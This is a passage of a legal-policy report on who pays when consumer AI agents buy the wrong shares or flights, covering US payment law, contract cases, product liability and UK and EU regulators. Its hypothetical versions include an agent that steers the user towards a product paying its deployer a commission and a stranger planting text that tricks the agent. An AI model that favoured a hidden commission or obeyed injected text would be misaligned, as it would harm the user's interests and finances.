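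The brokers' argument is strongest for a customer who designs a strategy, tests it and gives the agent money they can afford to lose. It is weaker for Maya, who only typed one sentence into an agent that another company had made. Robinhood said at launch that its coming AI products would be "geared toward the everyday investor", and a company that seeks such customers can expect many of them to write messages like hers.

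These arguments do not justify making the broker pay for every error by an outside agent. The broker never saw Maya's deadline, but it could still offer an inexpensive safeguard, such as a default cap on investment in any one sector. A broker without such a safeguard would have a weaker defence than one whose safeguard missed an unusual error.

### Maya's claim in each version

The contracts show how the companies want to divide losses, but a court may not enforce those terms. US brokers cannot contract out of Regulation Best Interest, so a disclaimer would not protect a broker whose agent had made a recommendation covered by that rule. If the broker had recommended nothing, it might not need the disclaimer. Much therefore depends on whom the law treats as having chosen the investment. Robinhood's customer agreement requires disputes to go to arbitration, and one panel's decision does not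 bind the next, so even a series of claims might not settle the question.

In version A, the agent misinterprets Maya's instructions, a risk Robinhood warns customers about. If she had connected an outside agent, her claim against the broker would be weak because the broker had not seen her message. If she had used the broker's own agent, she could argue that the broker knew about her deposit and recommended the stocks through its software.

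Maya could also seek compensation from the company that provides the outside agent. Robinhood tells customers that once their data reaches an AI provider, that provider's own terms govern it. Those terms may also limit what the provider pays for a mistake. Software companies often cap their liability at the fees a customer has paid. Suppose Maya pays $20 a month and the cap is one year's fees. If the cap is valid, she could recover at most $240, or 3 per cent of her $8,000 loss.

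In version B, the deployer steers her towards a product that pays it a commission. Under Robinhood's terms, customers "assume all risk" for an agent's orders. That is broad enough to cover this loss, but the failures listed in Robinhood's warning don't include an agent working for someone else's benefit. A customer who accepts that software makes mistakes has not knowingly accepted a hidden commission. Her best claim is against the deployer. It would be strongest if the law treated the deployer as an adviser, because an adviser must specifically disclose such a conflict.

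An in-app agent could create a similar conflict for the broker. Aristidou singles out agents that favour products with higher commissions, or that earn the platform payments for routing orders to particular trading firms. A broker earning such revenue could not blame an outside company for how its own agent ranked investments.

In version C, a stranger plants text that misleads the agent. The order still arrives through a connection that Maya authorised, and Robinhood's wording makes no exception for manipulated agents. Gerber thinks an agent's trades are very unlikely to count as invalid under current terms. Maya could argue that the broker's fraud controls should have caught the order, but a purchase of listed shares looks much less suspicious than a transfer to an unknown account. The House members asked the SEC whether it had assessed attacks of this kind.

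Maya would need records to prove any of the three versions. Robinhood says that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. In its launch announcement, Robinhood does not explain how staff would see a request typed into another company's app, or promise a refund if the trade doesn't match the request. Aristidou expects the first dispute in many lawsuits to be about whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, including the user's original instructions, the data the agent received and the version of the agent that acted. Robinhood logged prompts, responses and trades together during its employee test, but with an outside agent, the broker has the orders and the AI company has the conversation, so Maya may need evidence from both.

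## Who pays when an agent makes a wrong payment or purchase

If a thief had spent $8,000 with Maya's debit card, she would not have to prove that anyone was careless, because US payment law sets in advance how much a customer can lose to an unauthorised payment. If she reported the theft promptly, she would lose at most $50, and the bank or the merchant would bear the rest.

Regulation E, the federal rule on debit cards and other electronic transfers, does not cover Maya's shares because it excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell regulated securities. Suppose instead that she asks another agent to book a flight for no more than $200, and it buys one for $1,200. This instruction is much clearer than the one about her savings, and the receipt proves the mistake. She will probably still have to pay, because US law is likely to treat the purchase as one she authorised.

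### Limits and deadlines for debit payments

Under Regulation E, the customer's share of an unauthorised payment depends on how quickly she reports it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets three levels:

- **Up to $50** if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card or code is lost or stolen.
- **Up to $500** if she takes longer.
- **No limit on some later payments** if she does not report an unauthorised payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. She is then liable for further payments made after the 60 days and before her report, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented them.

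The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, gives an example in its official commentary, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. A customer learns on Monday that her card has been stolen but doesn't tell her bank until Friday. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. She pays $50 of the first purchase and $450 of the second, which brings her to the $500 limit. If the thief had spent $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she would have paid only $150, because she owes at most $50 for purchases the thief makes in the first two business days after she learns of the theft.

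A customer's carelessness, such as writing her PIN on the card, does not raise the limits on her liability, and the bank cannot raise them by contract. The bank therefore has a strong financial reason to detect fraud, which it can usually do better than its customers.

### How a customer authorises more than she intended

The limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. The exclusion ends when the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

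The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this to a relative or co-worker who borrows a card and spends more than the customer allowed. The customer is "fully liable". If the same reasoning covers AI agents, Maya loses her protection in four steps:

1. She gives the agent her debit card details, so she has furnished an access device.
2. The agent spends $1,200, which is $1,000 more than she allowed.
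3. Because she furnished the access, the payment does not count as unauthorised, and the $50 and $500 limits do not apply.
4. She tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments. Only later payments can count as unauthorised.

Disconnecting the agent in its own app may not be enough for the fourth step, because the notice has to reach the bank. The exception also covers only customers who end the agent's authority, not those who tell the bank about a $200 spending limit.

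Oddly, a customer who loses a card with the PIN written on it risks $50, while one who chooses an agent carefully and sets a limit risks everything the agent can spend. The rule makes more sense when a customer lets a relative, such as her brother, spend her money, because the bank cannot know what she told him and she can ask him to repay her. But an AI agent may serve millions of customers, and the company behind it may have disclaimed liability for its mistakes.

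The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* treats it as largely settled law that a user who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible to the bank for what the third party does with them, unless the user has revoked the access or the bank has breached its own security procedures. But Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls consumers' protections "murky", and lawyers in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect court cases over agents to test the limits of existing consumer law.

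Customers have even less protection with wire transfers. Under state commercial law, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment order even if nobody authorised it.

### Credit cards and apparent authority

Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, even if the cardholder reports it late. The cardholder owes nothing for an unauthorised order placed online with only the card's number and security code. These protections too depend on what "unauthorised" means.

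Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorised only if the person had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. State law usually decides whether someone had authority:

- **Actual authority** comes from what the cardholder told the person to do. Maya's agent had it up to $200.
- **Implied authority** covers what the task reasonably requires, such as paying a compulsory airport fee within the budget.
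- **Apparent authority** exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to believe reasonably that the person may use the card.

The airline received valid card details and a normal order and had no way of knowing about the $200 limit, so the agent may have had apparent authority for the whole $1,200. Under the CFPB's commentary, a cardholder whose relative exceeds her instructions is likewise liable until she tells the card issuer to stop accepting that person's charges. The court in *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* explained that the $50 liability limit does not cover charges that another person made with apparent authority.

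Paying the bill can also create apparent authority. In a case on FindLaw, an employee used her employer's American Express card without actual or implied authority. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the employer gave her apparent authority by repeatedly paying bills that listed her as a cardholder. By the same reasoning, a user who pays for several of an agent's odd purchases without complaint may find it harder to dispute the next one.

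If Maya paid by credit card, she can also dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If the issuer upholds the dispute, it credits her account and usually recovers the money through a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the merchant's bank and ultimately from the merchant. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, another law firm's analysis, a merchant can resist a chargeback for unauthorised use by proving that the cardholder authorised the payment. This is harder to prove when software placed the order.

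A chargeback would put the loss on the airline, which sold the ticket the agent ordered and could not have known about the mistake. Goodwin warns that customers who simply dislike an agent's choice will have a reason to describe it as a failed delivery. Merchants with many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing their payment processor. Large merchants may be able to negotiate contracts that make the agent's provider cover these losses, but small shops probably can't.

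### Whether software is a "person"

Both regulations refer to a "person" who uses the card or account, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but Maya still loses under both of the obvious ways to apply the definition.

If the agent is her tool, Maya initiated the payment herself, and it cannot be unauthorised because no other person was involved. If the company that operates the agent counts as the person who initiated the payment, she is liable for what it does until she tells the bank to stop, because she gave the company access to her account.

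Maya's best argument may be that she never furnished an access device, which Regulation E defines as something that "may be used by the consumer" to make transfers. Some payment systems give the agent a token, a substitute card number that only the agent can use. If Maya cannot use the token, she can argue that it is not an access device and that the exclusion does not apply. The payment would then be unauthorised, because the agent's company had no actual authority to spend $1,200. She would owe nothing if she reported it within 60 days of the statement, because the $50 and $500 levels apply only to payments made with an access device.

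This argument is untested, and the bank has two good replies. The definition of an access device is broad, and Maya received a benefit, since she has a ticket in her name.

The wording matters even more in version C, where a stranger plants text to trick the agent into paying them. In its comments on Regulation E, the CFPB counts a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud. The stranger never obtained Maya's card details, because the agent used them on the stranger's behalf. The equivalent comment on Regulation Z also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which fits the stranger much better. Maya would have a stronger claim if the agent had used a credit card.

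Liability may also differ if the bank supplies the agent. Under a CFPB comment on Regulation E, customers are not liable for mistaken transfers initiated by a bank's employee. An agent that the bank runs looks more like an employee than like a relative who has borrowed the customer's card, though the CFPB wrote the comment with people in mind.

### A promise to cover agents' mistakes

American Express has offered to cover some of these losses. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that the company would protect customers against mistaken purchases by registered AI agents. Few people were shopping through agents at the time, so the promise would have cost little at first.

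According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company will cover a purchase on a US credit card if an AI agent departs from the request the customer confirmed. It will pay the full amount and other reasonable charges that result. The agent must be registered with American Express and must send it a record of the confirmed request. The customer must first try to return the purchase to the merchant, where possible.

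A $1,200 flight clearly exceeds a $200 limit, so Maya would qualify for the protection if she used a registered agent and the protection was in force. In spring 2026, the company still said it would offer the protection "in the future", and it had not finished the specifications for registering agents.

The table compares the likely results for the same $1,200 charge, assuming Maya cannot cancel the ticket. Most US airlines let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking if the flight is at least a week away, so a quick notification from the agent could help her more than any of these rules.

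| How the $1,200 charge arose | Maya's likely share | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used her debit card, and she reported it within two business days | Up to $50 | The bank or the merchant |
| Her agent used her debit card | $1,200 | Nobody |
| Her agent used her credit card | $1,200, unless a dispute succeeds | The airline, if it does |
| A registered agent used her American Express card, with the cover in force | $0 | American Express |

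American Express's promise does not cover every bad purchase. The company may reject a claim if the customer's request was subjective, such as one that used the words "best" or "really nice". An instruction like "moderate risk" would also be subjective. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight with an hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags in again. If that flight met every condition the customer had set, it would match the record and the promise would not cover it.

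The same is true of version B. Suppose two suitable flights cost $120 and $195, and the agent chooses the $195 flight because it pays a commission. The purchase is within the limit, so the record shows no mistake. The payment rules and the American Express promise provide compensation for certain transactions, but they do not require an agent to put the customer's interests first.

### Signed instructions and registered agents

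When an agent exceeds its instructions, the bank often has no record of them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates such a record. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it uses two documents, called mandates, that are cryptographically signed so that later changes can be detected. An intent mandate records the user's instruction and conditions such as the maximum price. A cart mandate records the specific purchase, which either the user approves or the agent makes within the limits already set. In Maya's case, the intent mandate would list a maximum of $200 and the cart mandate a price of $1,200, so a computer could block the payment before the airline received any money.

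AP2 does not determine who pays if nobody checks the mandates or the check fails, but it could affect the legal arguments. If the card issuer had received a signed $200 limit, it would have difficulty arguing that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to spend $1,200. The issuer could reply that, under the CFPB's commentary, the cardholder remains liable until she withdraws the agent's permission to use the card.

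The card networks have focused on identifying agents. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that Visa is adding credentials that let banks verify an agent during a transaction, and Mastercard issues tokens that link an agent to a customer's account and instructions. Merchants can then accept known agents and block unknown bots. According to Goodwin, Visa also requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. A company that follows these rules will probably avoid network penalties, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

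That claim, against the company that provides the agent, is probably Maya's best way to recover the extra $1,000. Payment law does not resolve it. The result depends on the contract, what she asked for, what the records show, and how courts treat agreements made by software.

### Why banks object

Some banks have written the customer's responsibility into their terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, effective 24 November 2026, says the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the full agreement as saying that an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Citibank's new terms went further that month, making customers responsible even for losses from a hacked agent, according to the Korean journalist 송 (2026) in *씨티은행, AI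 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임*.

Regulation E probably limits how far banks can rely on such terms. If a hacker steals Maya's login from the agent's company, the hacker's transfers should count as unauthorised because she did not give the hacker access. A contract cannot then make her pay more than the regulation allows. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair.

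Other banks are blocking agents or limiting their access. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase said in October it would block outside agents from customers' accounts, citing the danger of "rogue agents". Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who should be liable for payments that AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. In June, Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, raised the liability question with Congress, urging lawmakers to consider what should happen when an agent makes a payment without authority (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Bank Policy Institute*, 2026).

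The main objection to making banks refund agents' errors is that banks would be insuring other companies' software. A bank did not build the agent, cannot test it and may never see the customer's instructions. Refunds from the bank would also give the agent's developer less reason to prevent mistakes.

This objection is strongest when an agent logs in with the customer's password, and weaker for registered agents. American Express plans to insure other companies' software, but only if it has registered the agent and received the instruction. It can refuse to register an agent that makes too many mistakes. This insurance is harder to fund for debit cards, because federal law limits the fees large banks earn from each purchase.

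Banks have another reason to resist agents. Albu cites an economist at the investment firm Apollo who warned that agents could move customers' idle cash into accounts that pay more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3 per cent on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined profits. Blocking agents would protect those profits even if the agents never made a mistake, though the banks' concerns about liability may still be valid. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who is liable for its errors.

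### Payment rules in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss in the EU and £35 in the UK, whose rules derive from the same directive. This limit does not apply if the customer was grossly negligent, and a bank might argue that giving a password to an unlicensed agent was gross negligence. EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for PSD2 in November 2025, but it does not yet apply.

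Both sets of rules generally require the bank to check the customer's identity in two ways for an online payment, and to link that check to the amount and the recipient. Maya might therefore see a request on her phone to approve the $1,200. If she approved it without looking, she would have consented. If the payment was unauthorised and the bank had skipped a required check, she would bear none of the loss unless she had acted fraudulently.

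A customer can also claim a refund for an authorised payment made through a merchant if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to claim. Maya could argue that she had agreed only to a maximum of $200. The bank would answer that the agent's order specified $1,200.

European law also requires a licence for "payment initiation" companies, which start payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. These companies must carry insurance or a similar guarantee. If one of them causes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company. If an agent provider held such a licence, the bank would not have to bear the losses from unauthorised payments made by the provider's software. The rule still covers only unauthorised payments, so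 the provider could argue that Maya's consent covered the flight.

The UK has gone further for fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The scheme excludes card payments and honest mistakes, so it would not help with the flight. It was designed for people who have been deceived, and it is unclear whether it would cover a transfer in which the criminal manipulated only the customer's software.

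## How courts, statutes and regulators treat developers and deployers

Maya's claim for the extra $1,000 on her flight depends on the general law of contract, negligence and product liability. Her claim over the shares does too, if neither the broker nor the deployer owed her a duty under securities law. If the agent's order bound her to the seller, she bears the loss unless she can recover it from a company behind the agent.

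### Contracts made by software

In the United States, an order placed by a computer program generally binds the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers transactions without a person reviewing them. Under section 14, two such programs can make a contract even if no person knew about it or read its terms.

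The drafters treated the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They were thinking of software that follows preset instructions. But they recognised in their official comments that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts to interpret the definition to account for this. So an airline can probably hold Maya to the $1,200 ticket despite her $200 limit.

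Section 10 gives individuals a narrow right to cancel a transaction if they make an error while dealing with another party's program and the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from what they received. Companies can't remove this right by contract. It suits someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page.

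Read literally, section 10 does not protect Maya, because she didn't make the error herself. She could argue that if the agent is her tool, its errors also count as hers under section 10. But most airline websites show the price and ask the buyer to confirm it, so her agent had an opportunity to correct the error before it confirmed the purchase.

### Whose knowledge counts

A party can sometimes escape a contract because of a mistake, usually if the other side knew about it. That test is hard to apply when programs make the contract and nobody on either side is watching.

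Singapore's highest court dealt with this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut its trading program off from outside prices, and most orders disappeared from the exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to ask for 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few orders to calculate a price. Quoine's system began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade by buying ether for them at B2C2's price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

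The court held, by four to one, that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. Both programs always produced the same output from the same input, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. Quoine needed to show that he expected only a mistaken buyer to accept the price and meant to take advantage of that mistake, but it could not. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

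Neither approach helps Maya. The airline charged its normal fare, and whoever sold her the shares received the market price, so even an attentive human seller would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. Mance's approach would matter if her agent had paid $12,000 for a $120 ticket. The majority's approach is hard to apply to AI agents because no programmer chooses the prices an agent will accept, and the same request can lead to different orders.

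### Companies and their own chatbots

A company is unlikely to escape responsibility for the information its software gives customers. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that said the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

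In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

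The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot answered questions for the airline, whereas Maya's agent placed orders for her. The decision would help her more if the agent had also told her something false, such as that the portfolio was safe enough for her deposit, and she had therefore left the money there. An English court might reach a similar result. *Liability for AI harms*, the statement by English lawyers on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, accepts that a company may be liable for a chatbot's misleading statements if the company has adopted or authorised them, or presented them as its own.

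In a prominent case about consumers' own agents, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shops through its users' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, reasoning that a customer's permission was not permission from Amazon. An appeals court then suspended the order. The case could determine whether a platform can block agents, but it does not settle who pays when an agent with access buys the wrong thing.

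### Claims under the contract

The taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way to allocate AI risk, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Developers, software companies and business customers negotiate warranties, liability limits and promises to cover each other's losses. Maya negotiates none of these, and she normally can't enforce the promises the developer made to the deployer.

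A contract claim against the deployer has a great advantage for the consumer because contract law compensates people for purely financial losses. But the deployer wrote the contract, and its terms may promise only access to the software "as is" and cap what the consumer can recover.

Consumer law limits such terms more in some countries than in others. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company that sells a service to a consumer must perform it with reasonable care and skill and cannot exclude that duty. A court can also refuse to enforce an unfair term. But the duty covers only how the company does its work, so the deployer might have met it despite Maya's investment loss if it had tested its agent thoroughly on requests like hers. American consumers rely more on the wording of the contract and on a general rule against extremely unfair terms.

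### Negligence and purely financial loss

Without a useful contract, Maya would have to claim in negligence. SCL reports that the taskforce expects careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm, and expects that developers of specialised applications will often owe a duty of care. Developers of general-purpose models will usually be less exposed to liability when the harm comes from a use they could not foresee or that somebody else failed to test properly.

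On this view, a company that sells a trading agent is a better target for a legal claim than the company whose model it uses. English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, so they may follow the taskforce here too.

The taskforce also considered a case where, as in Maya's, the harm is purely economic. In its draft, described in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, an AI system wrongly predicts a commodity's price and a company makes a losing trade.

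The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows how sharply courts can separate such losses from physical damage. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory's owner recovered £368 for the metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches during the power cut, because no physical damage had caused that loss. California's Supreme Court applied a similar principle in 2019 to local businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak.

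Some legal systems generally bar people from recovering purely financial losses caused by someone else's carelessness. Judges worry that without this rule, one careless act could create enormous liability to an unlimited number of people. They also expect people to protect themselves against such losses by contract, but that reason is weak for a consumer who can only accept or reject a company's standard terms. French law, for example, has no such general bar.

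An exception applies to those who take responsibility for another person's financial interests. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after a bank wrongly vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could make a bank liable for financial loss. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". English law now lets courts disregard such a disclaimer if it is unfair and a business uses it against a consumer.

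This exception gives Maya her best negligence claim. The deployer invited her to describe her goals, received her message about the deposit and offered software that would act on it. She could argue that the deployer had taken responsibility for handling her savings with care. Her claim is much weaker against a developer that never dealt with her or a broker that saw only an order. In version C, her claim is also harder to make because a stranger deliberately caused the harm, and courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate wrong.

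She would also have to prove what went wrong. The deployer could blame the model, and the developer could blame the deployer's instructions to it. In version A, both could say that her message was ambiguous.

### Software as a defective product

Product liability is generally strict, so Maya would not have to prove carelessness. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for personal injury and some property damage. The taskforce concludes that the Act generally covers AI only if the AI is part of a physical product, which leaves out most stand-alone software.

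American courts have started to treat some AI applications as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, as far as the claims concerned the app's design. The parties settled in January 2026. Most US states don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss, so a claim over a bad trade would fail there.

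The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) notes that the EU's new Product Liability Directive provides for AI. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, courts can presume either point once the claimant shows that it is likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

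These rules would solve several of Maya's problems, but they do not cover her loss. The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss. Maya could claim the cost of restoring family photographs that a defective agent erased, but she would have to rely on national law to recover $8,000 it lost from her savings.

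The EU had also planned to make ordinary negligence claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

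The UK may follow the EU on software. In October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. The provisional proposals on its *Product liability* page would treat AI systems as products even when a company supplies them by download. Courts could presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, though the company could rebut the presumption. The proposals would also add compensation for psychiatric harm, damaged data and damage to property that people use both privately and for work, but not for a lost deposit.

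### Autonomy as a defence

In California, a company sued over a trade made by its AI cannot argue that nobody at the company chose the trade because the AI acted on its own. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm.

The law bars the argument that "the agent did it", but it does not create a new right to compensation. Maya would still need a valid claim, such as breach of contract or negligence, and would still face the rule on purely financial loss. Defendants can still dispute causation, blame another party or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A deployer could argue, for example, that no careful company would have foreseen how the agent would interpret her message.

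AB 316 also covers people who use AI. If Maya's agent harmed somebody else, she could not blame its autonomy either.

### What regulators have said

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The taskforce confirms that employers' liability for their staff does not extend to software. The CMA does not rely on that liability, because consumer law imposes duties on the business itself, and the business breaches them whether a person or a program misleads the customer. The CMA can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and the business may have to compensate consumers.

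Most of the CMA's examples involve a company's own customer service, but one resembles Maya's agent. In it, a comparison service uses an AI agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest matching deals. The service must disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. In version B, a deployer that hid its commission would therefore risk breaking UK consumer law. A deployer that clearly disclosed the commission would be much safer, even if its agent still favoured the product.

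The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law it explains is. New Zealand's Commerce Commission took the same approach on 18 November. Its guidance makes no new law but holds businesses responsible for AI tools they buy from outside providers, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

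The UK's four digital regulators addressed consumers' own AI agents in a joint statement on 30 October. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to these agents and how the CMA, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commission will work together. Each regulator can enforce its own rules, but the statement gives consumers no new rights.

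On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers on what the regulators expected of companies bringing these agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". He adds that the government has no published position on agents that use public services for citizens.

Eight days later, Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. The same day, the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had made its terms fairer to consumers after several weeks of discussions, but it did not identify the changes. It said that terms for AI agents should match the companies' marketing and should not surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. A company that advertised an agent as a safe way to manage savings could therefore have trouble relying on a term that made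 the customer bear every loss.

The discussions with Meta suggest that regulators can improve contracts without going to court. The CMA also gave users part of the work, strongly encouraging them to check an agent's permissions when they sign up and regularly afterwards.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency in the United States. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that it was too early for new laws on autonomous agents and that the FTC would enforce existing ones. He objected to describing agents in human terms, which he saw as a way for companies to avoid liability for results they had caused. He said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

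That comparison works well against a company that runs its own agent. It applies less clearly when a consumer gives the instruction, because Maya also told a tool to act. A deployer could use Ferguson's words to argue that the trades were hers. She could answer that the tool did not follow her instructions and that the deployer had designed it. Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" suggests that the FTC would want to see the records before deciding.

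Existing law also covers conduct unevenly. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents because those laws depend on a person's intent. The FTC can use its consumer protection powers without proving intent. But consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to obtain refunds for them.

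| Source | Legal force | Effect on Maya's position |
|---|---|---|
| UETA | Binding in states that have adopted it | Probably holds her to the agent's purchases |
| AB 316 | Binding in California | Removes one defence to a claim she must still prove |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding through national laws | Does not cover lost money |
| Taskforce statement | Not binding, but may persuade English judges | Supports a negligence claim against the deployer |
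| CMA guidance | Not binding, but explains law that is | Could lead to enforcement and compensation |
| DRCF joint statement | A statement of the regulators' position | Gives her no claim |
| FTC chair's remarks | One official's account of enforcement policy | Give her no claim |

### Which AI companies need a financial licence

Financial regulation would give Maya more protection than general consumer law, but only if it applies to the company behind her agent. Mills proposed that the authorities examine general-purpose AI that falls outside financial regulation. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

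Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Activities that may require authorisation include financial advice, payment services and arranging credit. The FCA says it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation, but only Parliament can change which activities require it.

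A product may come under regulation as it develops. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) gives the example of an application that starts by presenting financial information and later gains functions that are regulated. An assistant that explains to Maya what a sector fund is may need no licence. If an update lets it choose and buy the fund for her, the company may be managing investments, which is a regulated activity. The FCA has also told consumers that they can approve each transaction or set limits in advance. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator considers clear limits on agents necessary to protect consumers.

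Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a customer can generally undo an agreement with an authorised firm if an unauthorised company's regulated activity led to it. This applies even if the authorised firm only carried out the customer's instructions. The customer can recover the money they handed over and compensation for the resulting loss.

In *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021), an investor had moved about £50,000 into a pension run by an authorised provider after dealing with an unlicensed Spanish company. The money went into storage units, which proved a very poor investment. The Court of Appeal held that he could undo the agreement and recover from the provider, even though it had only followed his instructions. The judges reasoned that Parliament had meant providers to bear the risk of accepting business from unregulated companies.

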